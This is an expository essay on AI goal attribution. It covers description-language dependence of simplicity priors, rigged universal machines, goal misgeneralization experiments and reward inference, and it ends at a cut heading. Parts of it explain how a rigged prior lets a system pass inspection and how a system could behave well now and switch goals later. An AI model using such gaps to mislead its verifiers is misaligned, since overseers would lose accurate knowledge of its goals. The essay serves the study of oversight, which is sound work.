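# How goal attributions based on simplicity depend on the choice of description language

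## Attributing a goal by simplicity, and what a description language is

A goal attribution is a statement that a system has a certain goal, made to explain or predict what the system does. People make such statements about each other, animals and machines, such as that a dog wants to go out or that a thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. The practice has a more serious use with capable AI systems. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that AI safety depends on knowing a system's goals as well as its model of the world, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The verifier is the person who has to decide which of these describes a given system, and might be an engineer, an auditor or a regulator.

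Many different goals fit the same behaviour, so the verifier needs a way to choose among them. A common approach is to prefer the simplest goal that fits. Simplicity is usually measured by writing every candidate goal in one fixed code, called a description language, and counting the symbols. There are infinitely many description languages, and a goal that is short in one can be long in another. The choice of language may therefore change which goal the verifier attributes to an AI system, so the verifier needs to justify that choice.

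### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

An agent (a program that acts) might learn to find its way through training mazes where the exit is always a green square in the north-east corner. After training, it heads for the exit without a wrong turn. Its goal might be to reach green or to reach the north-east corner. Its behavior also fits the goals of getting as far as possible from the south-west corner, reaching a square that is both green and in the north-east, or pursuing one thing until some future date and then switching to another. All of these goals call for the same steps in the mazes it has encountered.

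Something very close to this happens in practice. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and they rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin always stood at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. The agent's goal could have been to go right, but Langosco and colleagues point out that heading for a tall wall that faces left would explain the same runs. They needed a further series of experiments to favour "go right".

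A verifier cannot shrug at the choice. Goals that agree about the past disagree about the future, and the future is what the attribution is for. Langosco and colleagues put the inference in the form of Bayes' rule. The stand-in for a goal is a reward function R, which scores states and actions. Given a recorded run τ,

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

The probability of a goal given the run is proportional to its prior (its probability before the run) times the probability of the run given that goal. If two goals make the run equally probable, their relative probability depends only on their priors.

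The prior should favour simple goals partly because science has long favoured simple theories. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace this preference to William of Ockham, who advised discarding all but the simplest theory that fits the observations. A goal tailored to each past run can fit any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict the next run. For trained systems, there is also a causal reason. Langosco and colleagues expect that training will often produce a substitute for the intended goal that is easier to learn, for instance because it uses simpler features or features that the network's structure favours. If training favours simple goals, a verifier who also favours them is making an informed guess about how the system came to be. The guess is reliable only to the extent that goals that are simple for the network are also short in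 the verifier's description language.

### Whether there is a fact to find

How much the choice of description language matters depends on what it is to have a goal. According to interpretationism, to have a goal is to be best interpreted as having it, with no further fact behind the interpretation. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) formulates the view roughly as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Hattiangadi and Stefansson name Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett as the classic sources. According to Chalmers, Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour alone, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about the person. If the best interpretation is partly a matter of simplicity, then the measure of simplicity helps to determine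 what the goal is, as well as helping to find it. Two verifiers who use different languages could then attribute different goals to the maze agent without either making a mistake, unless one of the languages is itself a mistake.

The rival view, representationalism, holds that a system has a goal only if some internal state represents that goal and plays the right causal role in the system's behaviour. On this view, whether a system has a goal is a fact about its internal workings and doesn't depend on how we describe it. The choice of description language is therefore a question of method, since a bad measure of simplicity can lead us to attribute the wrong goal but can't change the goal the system has. The wrong attribution can still do harm if a verifier acts on it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares the two views for language models and suggests that representationalists have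 the easier task, because researchers can inspect everything inside such a model, while the evidence from its behaviour is limited.

Interpretationists knew that interpretations could tie long before anyone proposed breaking the ties by description length. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, applies to AI agents the old worry of Quine and Davidson that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. Chalmers hopes for "thought logging", a running list of an AI system's beliefs and goals. The abstract's objection is that the contents of such a list would depend on prior interpretive choices. Chalmers also grants that theories which fix the content of a state by how the system uses it "often leave many indeterminacies". Decision theory doesn't easily solve the problem either. Its representation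 theorems turn a consistent pattern of preferences into probabilities and utilities, but Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that an interpretationist who relies on the existing theorems has three options, none of them acceptable.

The 2026 abstract concludes that one must either give up interpretationism or find stricter constraints. Simplicity could be such a constraint, but only after someone has picked a description language. Two goals that fit equally well will rarely have exactly the same length in that language, so simplicity will usually favor one of them. The indeterminacy may remain, however, in the choice of language.

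### Descriptions as programs

To see how far a goal attribution can shift with the description language, we need an exact definition of a description. In Rathmanner and Hutter's first example, a coffee mug with a word printed on it takes longer to describe than the same mug without the word, so the plain mug is simpler. Similarly, a row of one thousand 9s can be described in about twenty-five characters, while a thousand random digits have no complete description much shorter than the digits themselves.

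Everyday language is too imprecise to serve as a description language. For example, the phrase "the smallest number that twenty syllables cannot describe" describes that number in fifteen syllables, which is a contradiction. This is a version of Berry's paradox, which Bédard (2025) uses to introduce the subject in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently avoided the paradox by counting only descriptions that a computer can carry out.

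A program, in this setting, is a string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as its input. The machine works through it and either halts with some output or runs for ever. Most machines do one job. A universal machine can do the job of any other: it reads a code for some machine T, then a program q written for T, and outputs what T would have output on q. There are infinitely many universal machines, because there are infinitely many ways to code one machine for another. Whoever wants to measure simplicity picks one of them, U, as the reference machine, and its programs are then the description language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

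K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Goals fit into this scheme once the verifier writes them as strings, for example as the code of a reward function. In *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) define a complexity measure K_A for any computable function A, which they treat as a programming language. The subscript matters because a string's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Only after defining K_A do they ask whether some choices of A are better than others.

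No program can compute K_U(x) for every x, which also limits its use in practice. Bédard's proof uses Berry's paradox. If such a program existed, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number B. The short program would then be a description of that string much shorter than B bits, which is a contradiction. A verifier can therefore find a short program for a goal, which gives an upper bound on the goal's complexity, but has no general way to rule out a shorter one.

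Lengths become probabilities through the universal prior, which gives each computable hypothesis x the weight

2^(−K_U(x)).

Every additional bit halves the weight. These weights can work as a prior only if their sum does not exceed 1. Valid programs are therefore restricted so that none is the beginning of another, and Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum is at most 1. Rathmanner and Hutter value this prior for reconciling Ockham with Epicurus, who held that one should keep every theory that is consistent with the observations. The prior gives every computable hypothesis some weight and gives simpler ones more.

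The same prior can also be derived without explicitly assuming a preference for simplicity. If U's input is generated by coin flips, the probability that U outputs x is the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p that output x. Bédard proves that this sum never exceeds 2^(−K_U(x)) by more than a fixed factor. Treating random input strings of equal length as equally likely therefore yields a preference for outputs with short descriptions. Which outputs have short descriptions still depends on U, because another machine would turn the same flips into different outputs. Rathmanner and Hutter count this derivation as a justification of Ockham's razor and call the universal prior "completely objective", but they concede that the choice of reference machine still involves subjectivity.

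### The invariance theorem

The standard reply to this worry is a theorem. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof takes a few lines. Since U is universal, there is a program i, an interpreter, that makes U imitate V: when U reads i followed by any V-program q, it outputs what V outputs on q. Let q be the shortest V-program for x, so that its length is K_V(x). Then i followed by q is a U-program for x, and its length is length(i) + K_V(x). The shortest U-program for x cannot be longer than this one, and therefore

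K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(i).

The same argument with the machines swapped, using a program j that makes V imitate U, gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + length(j). The constant c is the larger of the two lengths, and it doesn't depend on x because neither i nor j does. The length of the shortest such interpreter is the translation constant from one machine to the other. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff suggest picturing it as the length of a LISP program that runs programs written in A.

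A universal machine can imitate every other machine, but that alone does not qualify it as a reference machine. The proof also needs U to accept V's programs as they stand, with only a fixed prefix in front. Bédard describes a universal machine that accepts programs only in unary notation, as a row of 1s whose number encodes the program. Its inputs grow exponentially with the length of the original programs, so no constant bounds the difference.

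The theorem gives a single bound for all objects. If the constant is a thousand bits and the object's complexity is ten million, the two machines agree to within 0.01 per cent. Bédard can therefore reasonably call the difference irrelevant for long enough strings, while granting that the constant "may be large". Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, expected "reasonable" machines to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique. But "reach green" is much shorter, and for an object that takes a dozen bits to describe, an uncertainty of hundreds of bits is too large for the complexity to be informative.

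Nor does the theorem preserve the order of two given objects, which is what a verifier with two candidate goals cares about. Write a for the translation constant when V imitates U, and b for the constant when U imitates V. Then K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + a, and K_V(y) is at least K_U(y) − b. Subtract, and

K_V(x) − K_V(y) ≤ K_U(x) − K_U(y) + a + b.

If x is shorter than y on U by more than a + b bits, it must also be shorter on V. If the gap is smaller, the theorem does not rule out a reversal. Because the prior has these lengths in the exponent, moving from U to V can change the prior odds between two goals by a factor of up to 2^(a + b).

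### One maze in two languages

The maze agent shows how little it takes. Suppose that language A has short words for colours and has to spell out places by their coordinates, while language B has short words for compass directions and has to spell out colours as ranges of pixel values. Neither is a silly language. Let the lengths of the two goals be these:

| Goal | Length in A | Prior weight in A | Length in B | Prior weight in B |
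|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach green | 3 bits | 1/8 | 12 bits | 1/4096 |
| Reach the north-east corner | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 3 bits | 1/8 |

A verifier who uses A begins with odds of 2^(12 − 3) = 2^9 = 512 to 1 that the agent is after green, while one who uses B begins with the same odds that it is after the corner. The invariance theorem allows this disagreement. Each goal's length changes by 9 bits between the languages, so the theorem requires only that both translation constants be at least 9. An interpreter would almost certainly be longer than that, since 9 bits is barely more than one typed character.

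Both verifiers now watch the training runs. In every training maze the green square is the north-east square, so an agent that seeks green and an agent that seeks the corner take the same routes. Each recorded run is therefore equally probable under either goal, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The combined ratio for any number of such runs is also 1, so more data of this kind will never change the verifiers' odds. Each stays at 512 to 1, in opposite directions, and their odds still differ by a factor of 512 × 512, or 262,144.

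A single test of another kind will distinguish the two goals. In this test, the green square is in the south-west and the north-east corner is empty. If the agent pursues its goal without error, its behaviour has probability 1 under one goal and 0 under the other, which settles the question whatever the prior odds were. An agent that makes errors may need slightly more testing. If it goes to the wrong place once in a hundred runs, a walk to the empty corner shifts the odds by a factor of 99 towards the corner. For the verifier who uses A, the odds fall from 512 to 1 for green to about 5 to 1 for green. A second walk to the corner makes them about 19 to 1 for the corner.

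Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original target in colour but not in shape, in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving aside those in which the red line blocked the way.

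"Yellow" is not necessarily the naturally simpler description. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then tested each agent on pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything it had been trained to reach. In their mazes, shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour did. A verifier that always ranked one feature above the other would have misjudged one of these experiments. Brown and Young's results are otherwise encouraging for goal attribution. They gave every object one score per agent, and in almost 90 per cent of held-out comparisons those scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often, even though the training had not required such consistency.

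Such tests must define pursuit carefully. In the small mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. It took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent, so an agent's route is better evidence of pursuit than its final position.

A test also distinguishes only between the goals that the verifier thought to compare. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach cheese. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, and in others it goes to the top right corner instead. A verifier who tested it in only one maze would have concluded that its goal was whichever of the two it reached there. A verifier who has seen both behaviors needs a longer hypothesis, perhaps a rule that trades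 closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner. Many such rules fit the mazes tried so far but predict different behavior in untried ones. To choose among them, the verifier must again compare their lengths in some description language.

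## Universal machines rigged to favour one answer

A sensible engineer might choose the vocabulary of Language A or Language B, but a reference machine need not have a sensible vocabulary. It only has to be able to simulate any other machine after reading a fixed prefix for that machine. Its designer is otherwise free to decide what it does, and can give one chosen object a very short program.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of this. Let s be the string of results from a million coin tosses. A natural machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000) when its input comes from coin flips. Müller then defines a second machine, U_bad, which prints s if its first input bit is 0. If the first bit is 1, U_bad drops it and runs as U_nice would on the rest.

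U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 in front of it. But half of all random inputs start with 0, so s has a probability of just over 1/2 on U_bad. Every other string is only one bit more complex than on U_nice. Müller thinks 2^(−1,000,000) is clearly the better answer, but finds nothing in algorithmic information theory that marks U_bad as the worse machine.

The invariance theorem still holds, with a translation constant of about a million bits, because U_nice needs the whole of s to imitate U_bad. Excluding U_bad for that reason and keeping to machines that are closer together would still allow large differences between goals. Kolmogorov, in the passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, doubted that anyone could single out one machine "without explicit arbitrariness", and he allowed for differences of hundreds of bits between reasonable machines. If switching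 from one reasonable machine to another makes one goal's description 100 bits longer and leaves the other's unchanged, the prior odds between the two goals change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that if the length of every hypothesis differs by at most c bits between two machines, its prior weight differs by a factor of at most 4^c. One factor of 2^c comes from the difference in length, and the other from rescaling each machine's weights to sum to 1.

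### Reversing the ranking of two goals

Most goals that a verifier seriously considers are far shorter than a million bits, and the same trick works on them with a far smaller change to the machine. Let g1 and g2 be two goals that fit everything a system has done so far, with K_U(g1) = 20 and K_U(g2) = 30. Let V be a machine that prints g2 on the input 0 and, on any input that begins with 1, runs U on the bits after the 1.

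| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| Length of g1 | 20 bits | 21 bits |
| Length of g2 | 30 bits | 1 bit |
| Prior odds | 1,024 to 1 for g1 | 1,048,576 to 1 for g2 |

The ranking has reversed, and the odds have changed by a factor of 2^30. To imitate V, U needs an interpreter containing the 30-bit program for g2 and a few instructions that read the next bit, run the stored program if the bit is 0, and otherwise run whatever follows. These instructions take c bits, where c is the same for every goal. The interpreter is therefore 30 + c bits long, and the 30 bits that rig it towards g2 take up less space than four typed characters.

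The rigging can also be less obvious. If V printed g2 only after fifteen 0s, g2 would still have a shorter description than g1, at 15 bits against 21, and would be favoured at odds of 64 to 1. A verifier can also end up with such a machine unintentionally. Programming languages come with libraries, in which a short name stands for a long piece of code. Once someone has written a routine for finding corners, corner-seeking goals can be described in fewer bits.

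The invariance theorem guarantees that U and V rank two goals in the same order only if the gap between the goals exceeds a + b, the sum of the two translation constants. Here a, the constant when V imitates U, is 1, and b is 30 + c, but the gap under U is only 10 bits. The theorem therefore allows V to favour g2 by up to 21 + c bits. V actually favours it by 20, which is close to that limit.

If every universal machine is allowed, then for any two goals and any reference machine, some other machine reverses their simplicity ranking. The gap between the goals' description lengths on the reference machine can't exceed the longer of the two lengths. A machine rigged to favour the goal with the longer description has translation constants that add up to slightly more than that length, so the gap is never large enough to guarantee that the order stays the same.

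The margin rule is useful only to a verifier who has already limited which machines count. Suppose that any two admissible machines can imitate each other with interpreters of at most 100 bits. Then switching between them cannot reverse a ranking when the gap is more than 200 bits. A "goal" that lists a maze agent's moves in a hundred runs of twenty steps takes 4,000 bits, at two bits per move, if the list has no pattern that would shorten it. It will rank below "reach green" on every admissible machine.

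By contrast, the goal "reach green until a certain date, then reach the corner" takes only around 30 bits more than plain "reach green": about 15 for a date in the next hundred years, perhaps 12 for the second goal, and a few for the switch. That gap is far too small to be safe. The rule therefore protects the verifier against absurdly tailored goals, but not against a system that behaves well now and would do something else later, which is the case a verifier has most reason to worry about.

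### An ideal agent with a rigged prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, worked out how much harm this freedom can do. They study an agent choosing actions, but their main tool applies directly to a verifier choosing a goal.

At each step in their setting, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under a universal prior over computable environments. No program can do this calculation exactly, so real programs can at most approximate AIXI.

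Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. They wanted to capture an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they defined the intelligence of a policy π as

Υ_U(π) = Σ 2^(−K_U(μ)) × value(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and value(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in μ, which never exceeds 1. A policy scores well if it earns a lot in environments with short descriptions. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the measure's virtues but granted that a different machine could change which of two agents scores higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machines were simple.

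Leike and Hutter's results on this question are, in their own words, "entirely negative". They start from a lemma about mixing. A prior counts as universal if it gives every computable environment more than zero weight and the weights sum to at most 1. Take any universal prior, shrink all its weights to a thousandth of their size, and give the 0.999 that this frees up to one favourite environment. Every environment still has some weight and the sum is still at most 1, so the new prior is universal too. In general, if ξ is the average of all environments under a universal prior, and ρ is any single computable environment, then

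ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is again the average under some universal prior, for any rational q above 0 and q′ of at least 0 whose sum is at most 1.

Suppose the machine favours an environment where one opening action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and another leads to a reward of 0 for ever. If this environment has 0.999 of the weight, then whatever policies do afterwards, those that open with the first action have an intelligence above 0.999 and those that open with the second have an intelligence below 0.001.

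The *indifference prior* makes all policies equally good for an agent that counts rewards only over a fixed lifetime of m steps. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, the rigged machine reads the first m bits of its program as a random pad and flips the agent's action at each step where the pad has a 1. It then passes the resulting actions to the ordinary machine U. All pads have the same weight, so U receives every sequence of actions with equal weight, whatever the agent does. The agent's choices therefore make no difference to its expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

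The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy π the designer chooses. Leike and Hutter construct an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary average ξ while the agent follows π, but switches to "hell", a reward of 0 for ever, at the first departure. They then mix the two, with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, for some small number ε. If ε is 0.01, ν has a hundred times the weight of ξ. AIXI then expects a departure from π to lead to hell with probability 100/101, so the expected reward for departing is at most 1/101, which is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 for doing so.

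Experience doesn't correct the agent's mistake. While the agent follows π, both environments predict the same observations, so the odds between them stay at 100 to 1. The agent could tell them apart only by departing from π, but under its prior every departure has a lower expected reward than following π. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, it earns 1/3 on average, which is enough to keep AIXI following it even though random guessing would earn 1/2.

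A suitable dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's Legg-Hutter intelligence close to the minimum, as measured on the original machine, by making AIXI imitate a computable policy that scores almost as low as any policy can. Changing the measure's prior instead of AIXI's can also lower the score. If the measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, AIXI scores close to 0, while any policy with a different first action scores close to 1. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the maximum if the measure uses a prior that is dogmatic about that policy.

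### Asking for short interpreters

An obvious remedy is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine U can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. Leike and Hutter test this remedy by giving upper bounds on the lengths of the interpreters that their own constructions need. All complexities in the table are measured on U, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself.

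| Prior | Bits for U to imitate the rigged machine | Bits for the rigged machine to imitate U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The demand has to hold in both directions, because a verifier who checked only one would let one of two rigged machines through. U_bad can imitate U_nice with a single bit, so its flaw is visible only in how hard it is for U_nice to imitate U_bad. With the indifference prior, the flaw is visible only in the other direction. For a lifetime of a million steps, the number m is easy to describe, so U can imitate the rigged machine with a short program, while the rigged machine may need a million bits to imitate U.

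Checking imitation in both directions excludes U_bad and the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but not the dogmatic prior when π is simple. With ε at one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs 10 bits to imitate U. The number of bits U needs to imitate the rigged machine depends mainly on K(π), which is about as small as it can be when the policy is "do nothing". The machine V, which reversed the ranking of g1 and g2, passes the check for the same reason. Excluding V would require a bound below about 30 bits, which hardly any two independently designed machines would meet.

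The remedy also presupposes a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this only replaces the original choice with the choice of that machine. V illustrates their objection, because the distance between U and V is the same in either direction. Someone used to V would regard U as a slightly odd machine that lacks a short code for g2.

Averaging over all universal machines moves the choice of machine into the choice of weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that any such average, with positive weight on every universal machine, is itself the universal prior of some single machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its universal prior replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary machine and encoding, and therefore aims for a theorem that holds for every choice of machine. According to *Realism about the external world*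 (2026), this is normal practice in algorithmic information theory, where theorems hold for every universal machine. A verifier who adopted this standard could never call one goal simpler than another, because for every pair of goals some universal machine reverses the order.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their favourite languages, but they would have to count the length of the interpreter too. This would stop the trick with V, because the one-bit program for g2 would count as 1 bit plus the 30 + c bits of the interpreter, which is more than the 30 bits needed on U. It would also prevent a verifier from choosing a language after seeing what verdict it gives. Verdicts would then be consistent, but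 they could still be wrong if the agreed machine has a short program for the wrong goal.

### A rigged prior over goals

The mixing lemma needs only a countable list of hypotheses and a prior that gives each of them some weight, so it applies unchanged to goals. Let w be a universal prior over goals and let g* be any goal. Multiplying every weight in w by 0.001 and then adding 0.999 to the weight of g* produces a new prior. This prior still gives every computable goal some weight, but it favours g* over each other goal by odds of at least 999 to 1. The change adds about 10 bits to the length of every other goal.

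So a verifier who reports using a universal prior has told us almost nothing about which goal the prior favours. The verifier could conclude that the maze agent wants to reach green until 2040 and then run for the south-west corner. Every run before 2040 fits that goal as well as it fits plain "reach green", so those runs leave the odds at 999 to 1 or more in favour of the 2040 goal. A developer who wants a system to pass an inspection can use the same construction to choose a prior that puts 0.999 on a harmless goal, and every past run that fits that goal will seem to confirm it.

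Universal priors are still useful because they give every computable goal a nonzero probability, so evidence can in principle overturn any of these verdicts. If each test that separates two goals shifts the odds by a factor of 99, as in the maze, two tests can overturn odds of 999 to 1. Sixteen would overcome even the factor of 2^100 that Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits might introduce.

### Whether data wash out the prior

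Defenders of universal priors often reply that the choice of machine matters only at the start, because its effect fades as data accumulate. This reply has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose that the machine U can imitate a predictor M once it has read a prefix of ℓ bits. Then U gives every string x more than 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that M gives it. If a predictor's total loss on x is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to x, then U's total loss exceeds M's by less than ℓ bits. Young stresses that this bound is finite for every machine but can be arbitrarily large on a badly chosen one. The bound doesn't grow with the amount of data, so the average excess loss per observation becomes negligible.

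The rigged machine V imitates U after reading a single bit, so over any amount of data its total loss is at most one bit greater than U's. Someone who wants only predictions therefore loses little by using V, but a verifier can't tell from a good record of prediction whether someone has rigged the language.

A stronger result, standard in Bayesian statistics, is that if two priors agree on which events have probability zero, their predictions about all future data almost certainly converge as both are updated on the same observations. Universal priors meet this condition because each assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other universal prior assigns it.

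But exact universal priors are not computable, so a verifier who wants numbers has to use a computable approximation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior fails on some computable sequence. Such a sequence can be built bit by bit, by working out which next bit the prior makes more likely and writing down the other one. The prior never does better than guessing on this sequence, and gives it probability zero. A second computable prior fails on a sequence of its own, but may well give the first prior's sequence a positive probability. The two priors then disagree about which events have probability zero, and the theorem no longer applies. At least one of them must also allow some chance that further shared evidence drives them towards complete disagreement.

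Defenders of universal priors can appeal to convergence to answer the complaint that these priors depend on a language, but convergence is guaranteed only for priors that nobody can compute. If they use computable approximations instead, they lose the guarantee. They could admit only approximations that agree about what is impossible. But those approximations would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is a substantive assumption about the world of the kind universal priors were supposed to avoid. Defenders could also insist that an agent's real prior is the uncomputable one and that the approximations only estimate it. It is hard to see what would make this true of a person or a machine that can act only on what it can compute.

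Li and Teng show how an approximation can go wrong even when it is very close to the ideal. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening stretch of data a probability of only 2^(−30), but one environment always produces it. If the predictor is changed to guess at random for a million steps after this opening, its average loss rises by less than a thousandth of a bit, because the opening almost never occurs. In the environment that always produces the opening, however, all million predictions are useless. Li and Teng prove that the worst-case damage grows in proportion to 2^(K(μ)), where K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, although the average damage over all environments stays small. Which environments count as rare depends on the reference machine. If an approximation is trained under one machine's prior and tested under another's, their bound on the extra error includes the approximation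 gap multiplied by 4^c, where c is the number of bits by which the machines differ. For a difference of only 10 bits, that factor is about a million.

Even if predictions converged perfectly, the verifier's main problem would remain. The verifiers who use languages A and B make identical predictions in the training mazes from the first run onwards, yet they still disagree about the goal. If a maze that separates the two goals turns up later, they will agree, but by then they will have seen the behaviour that the goal attribution was supposed to predict.

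AIXI has the same limitation. It learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but generally not those of actions it never takes, so a dogmatic prior can go uncorrected. Leike and Hutter discuss adding deliberate exploration, as in Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which explores enough that its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. They are not sure that approaching the optimum on average is a good standard, since BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

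A verifier explores by running tests that separate the candidate goals. In a maze this takes almost no effort, because the verifier can move the green square and watch what the system does. If the candidate goals differ only in what the system would do with control of a power grid, nobody should run the decisive test on a real grid. The verifier can simulate the grid, but this helps only if the system behaves in the simulation as it would outside it.

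## Inferring rewards from behaviour when rationality is unknown

Even if the verifier could safely run every test, on real power grids as well as in mazes, the results might not settle what the system's goal is. When the maze agent walked to the empty corner, the verifier counted the walk as evidence that the agent wanted the corner, on the assumption that it goes to the wrong place only once in a hundred runs. An agent that wants green, but reliably goes wrong whenever green is not in the corner, would take the same walk.

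Inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from behaviour, usually by assuming that the observed agent is rational apart from some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption and ask whether a preference for simplicity can replace it. They write about human preferences, but their mathematics applies to anything that has a policy. They conclude that it can't, for a different reason than the problem with rigged machines. Reasonable description languages mostly give similar results here, but those results are of little use to a verifier.

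### Policies as planner-reward pairs

The environment has a set of states, a finite set of actions and a rule for which state is likely to follow which action. A policy π assigns one action to each state. A reward function R assigns each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so p contains all of the system's foresight, blind spots and biases. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

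Armstrong and Mindermann assume the verifier knows the system's policy π completely, including what the system would do in states that never come up, so watching it for longer adds nothing. They then prove that every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, in the sense that some planner p gives p(R) = π. The one-line proof lets p return π whatever reward function it receives.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so nobody needs to resolve that ambiguity. If the agent makes no mistakes, the verifier can work out whether its goal is green or the corner by watching it in enough different mazes, but the new ambiguity remains however many mazes the verifier uses.

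Failing to identify the reward function can also lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward the best policy would earn and the reward the actual policy earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown that whatever policy a machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible. If behaviour rules out no reward function, a machine built to serve the inferred one could therefore have regret that large.

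All compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so a verifier who only wants to predict the current system can use any of them. The choice matters once the planner changes. If further training removes the system's mistakes without changing its goal, its new behaviour depends on which of its earlier actions were mistakes.

### Five readings of one policy

A hypothetical agent has three states, each a junction where one path leads to a green square and the other to a corner. Two junctions are well lit and the third is dim. The agent takes the green path at both lit junctions and the corner path at the dim one. Most people would guess that it wants to reach the green square and can't make out colours in poor light. The table gives that interpretation and four others. Each cell shows the reward for the green path, then the reward for the corner path.

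| Reading | Each lit junction | Dim junction | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants green, goes wrong in dim light | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Takes the higher reward in good light, the lower in dim light |
| Wants nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows a fixed list: green, green, corner |
| Wants to do exactly what it does | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the higher reward |
| Wants not to do what it does | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lower reward |
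| Wants to avoid green, goes wrong in good light | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Takes the lower reward in good light, the higher in dim light |

Every row produces the same three moves. The second, third and fourth rows are the planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and anyone can build them for any policy. The "wants nothing" reading combines a reward of zero everywhere with the indifferent planner p_π, which returns π whatever the reward. The "wants to do exactly what it does" reading uses the greedy planner p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function R_π gives 1 for the action that π would take and 0 for any other.

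The remaining degenerate pair negates both the planner and the reward function. The negated planner, −p, treats each reward function R as p would treat −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R) and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R). The last row of the table negates both parts of the sensible reading in the first row.

Each row has different implications for how to help this agent. On the first reading, a lamp at the dim junction would help. If the agent wants to do exactly what it does, it already has everything it wants. On the last reading, it would be better off with all the lights out. Armstrong has said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to resemble the third row, in that they treat every decision as the best one the person could have made.

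### What reasonable languages agree on

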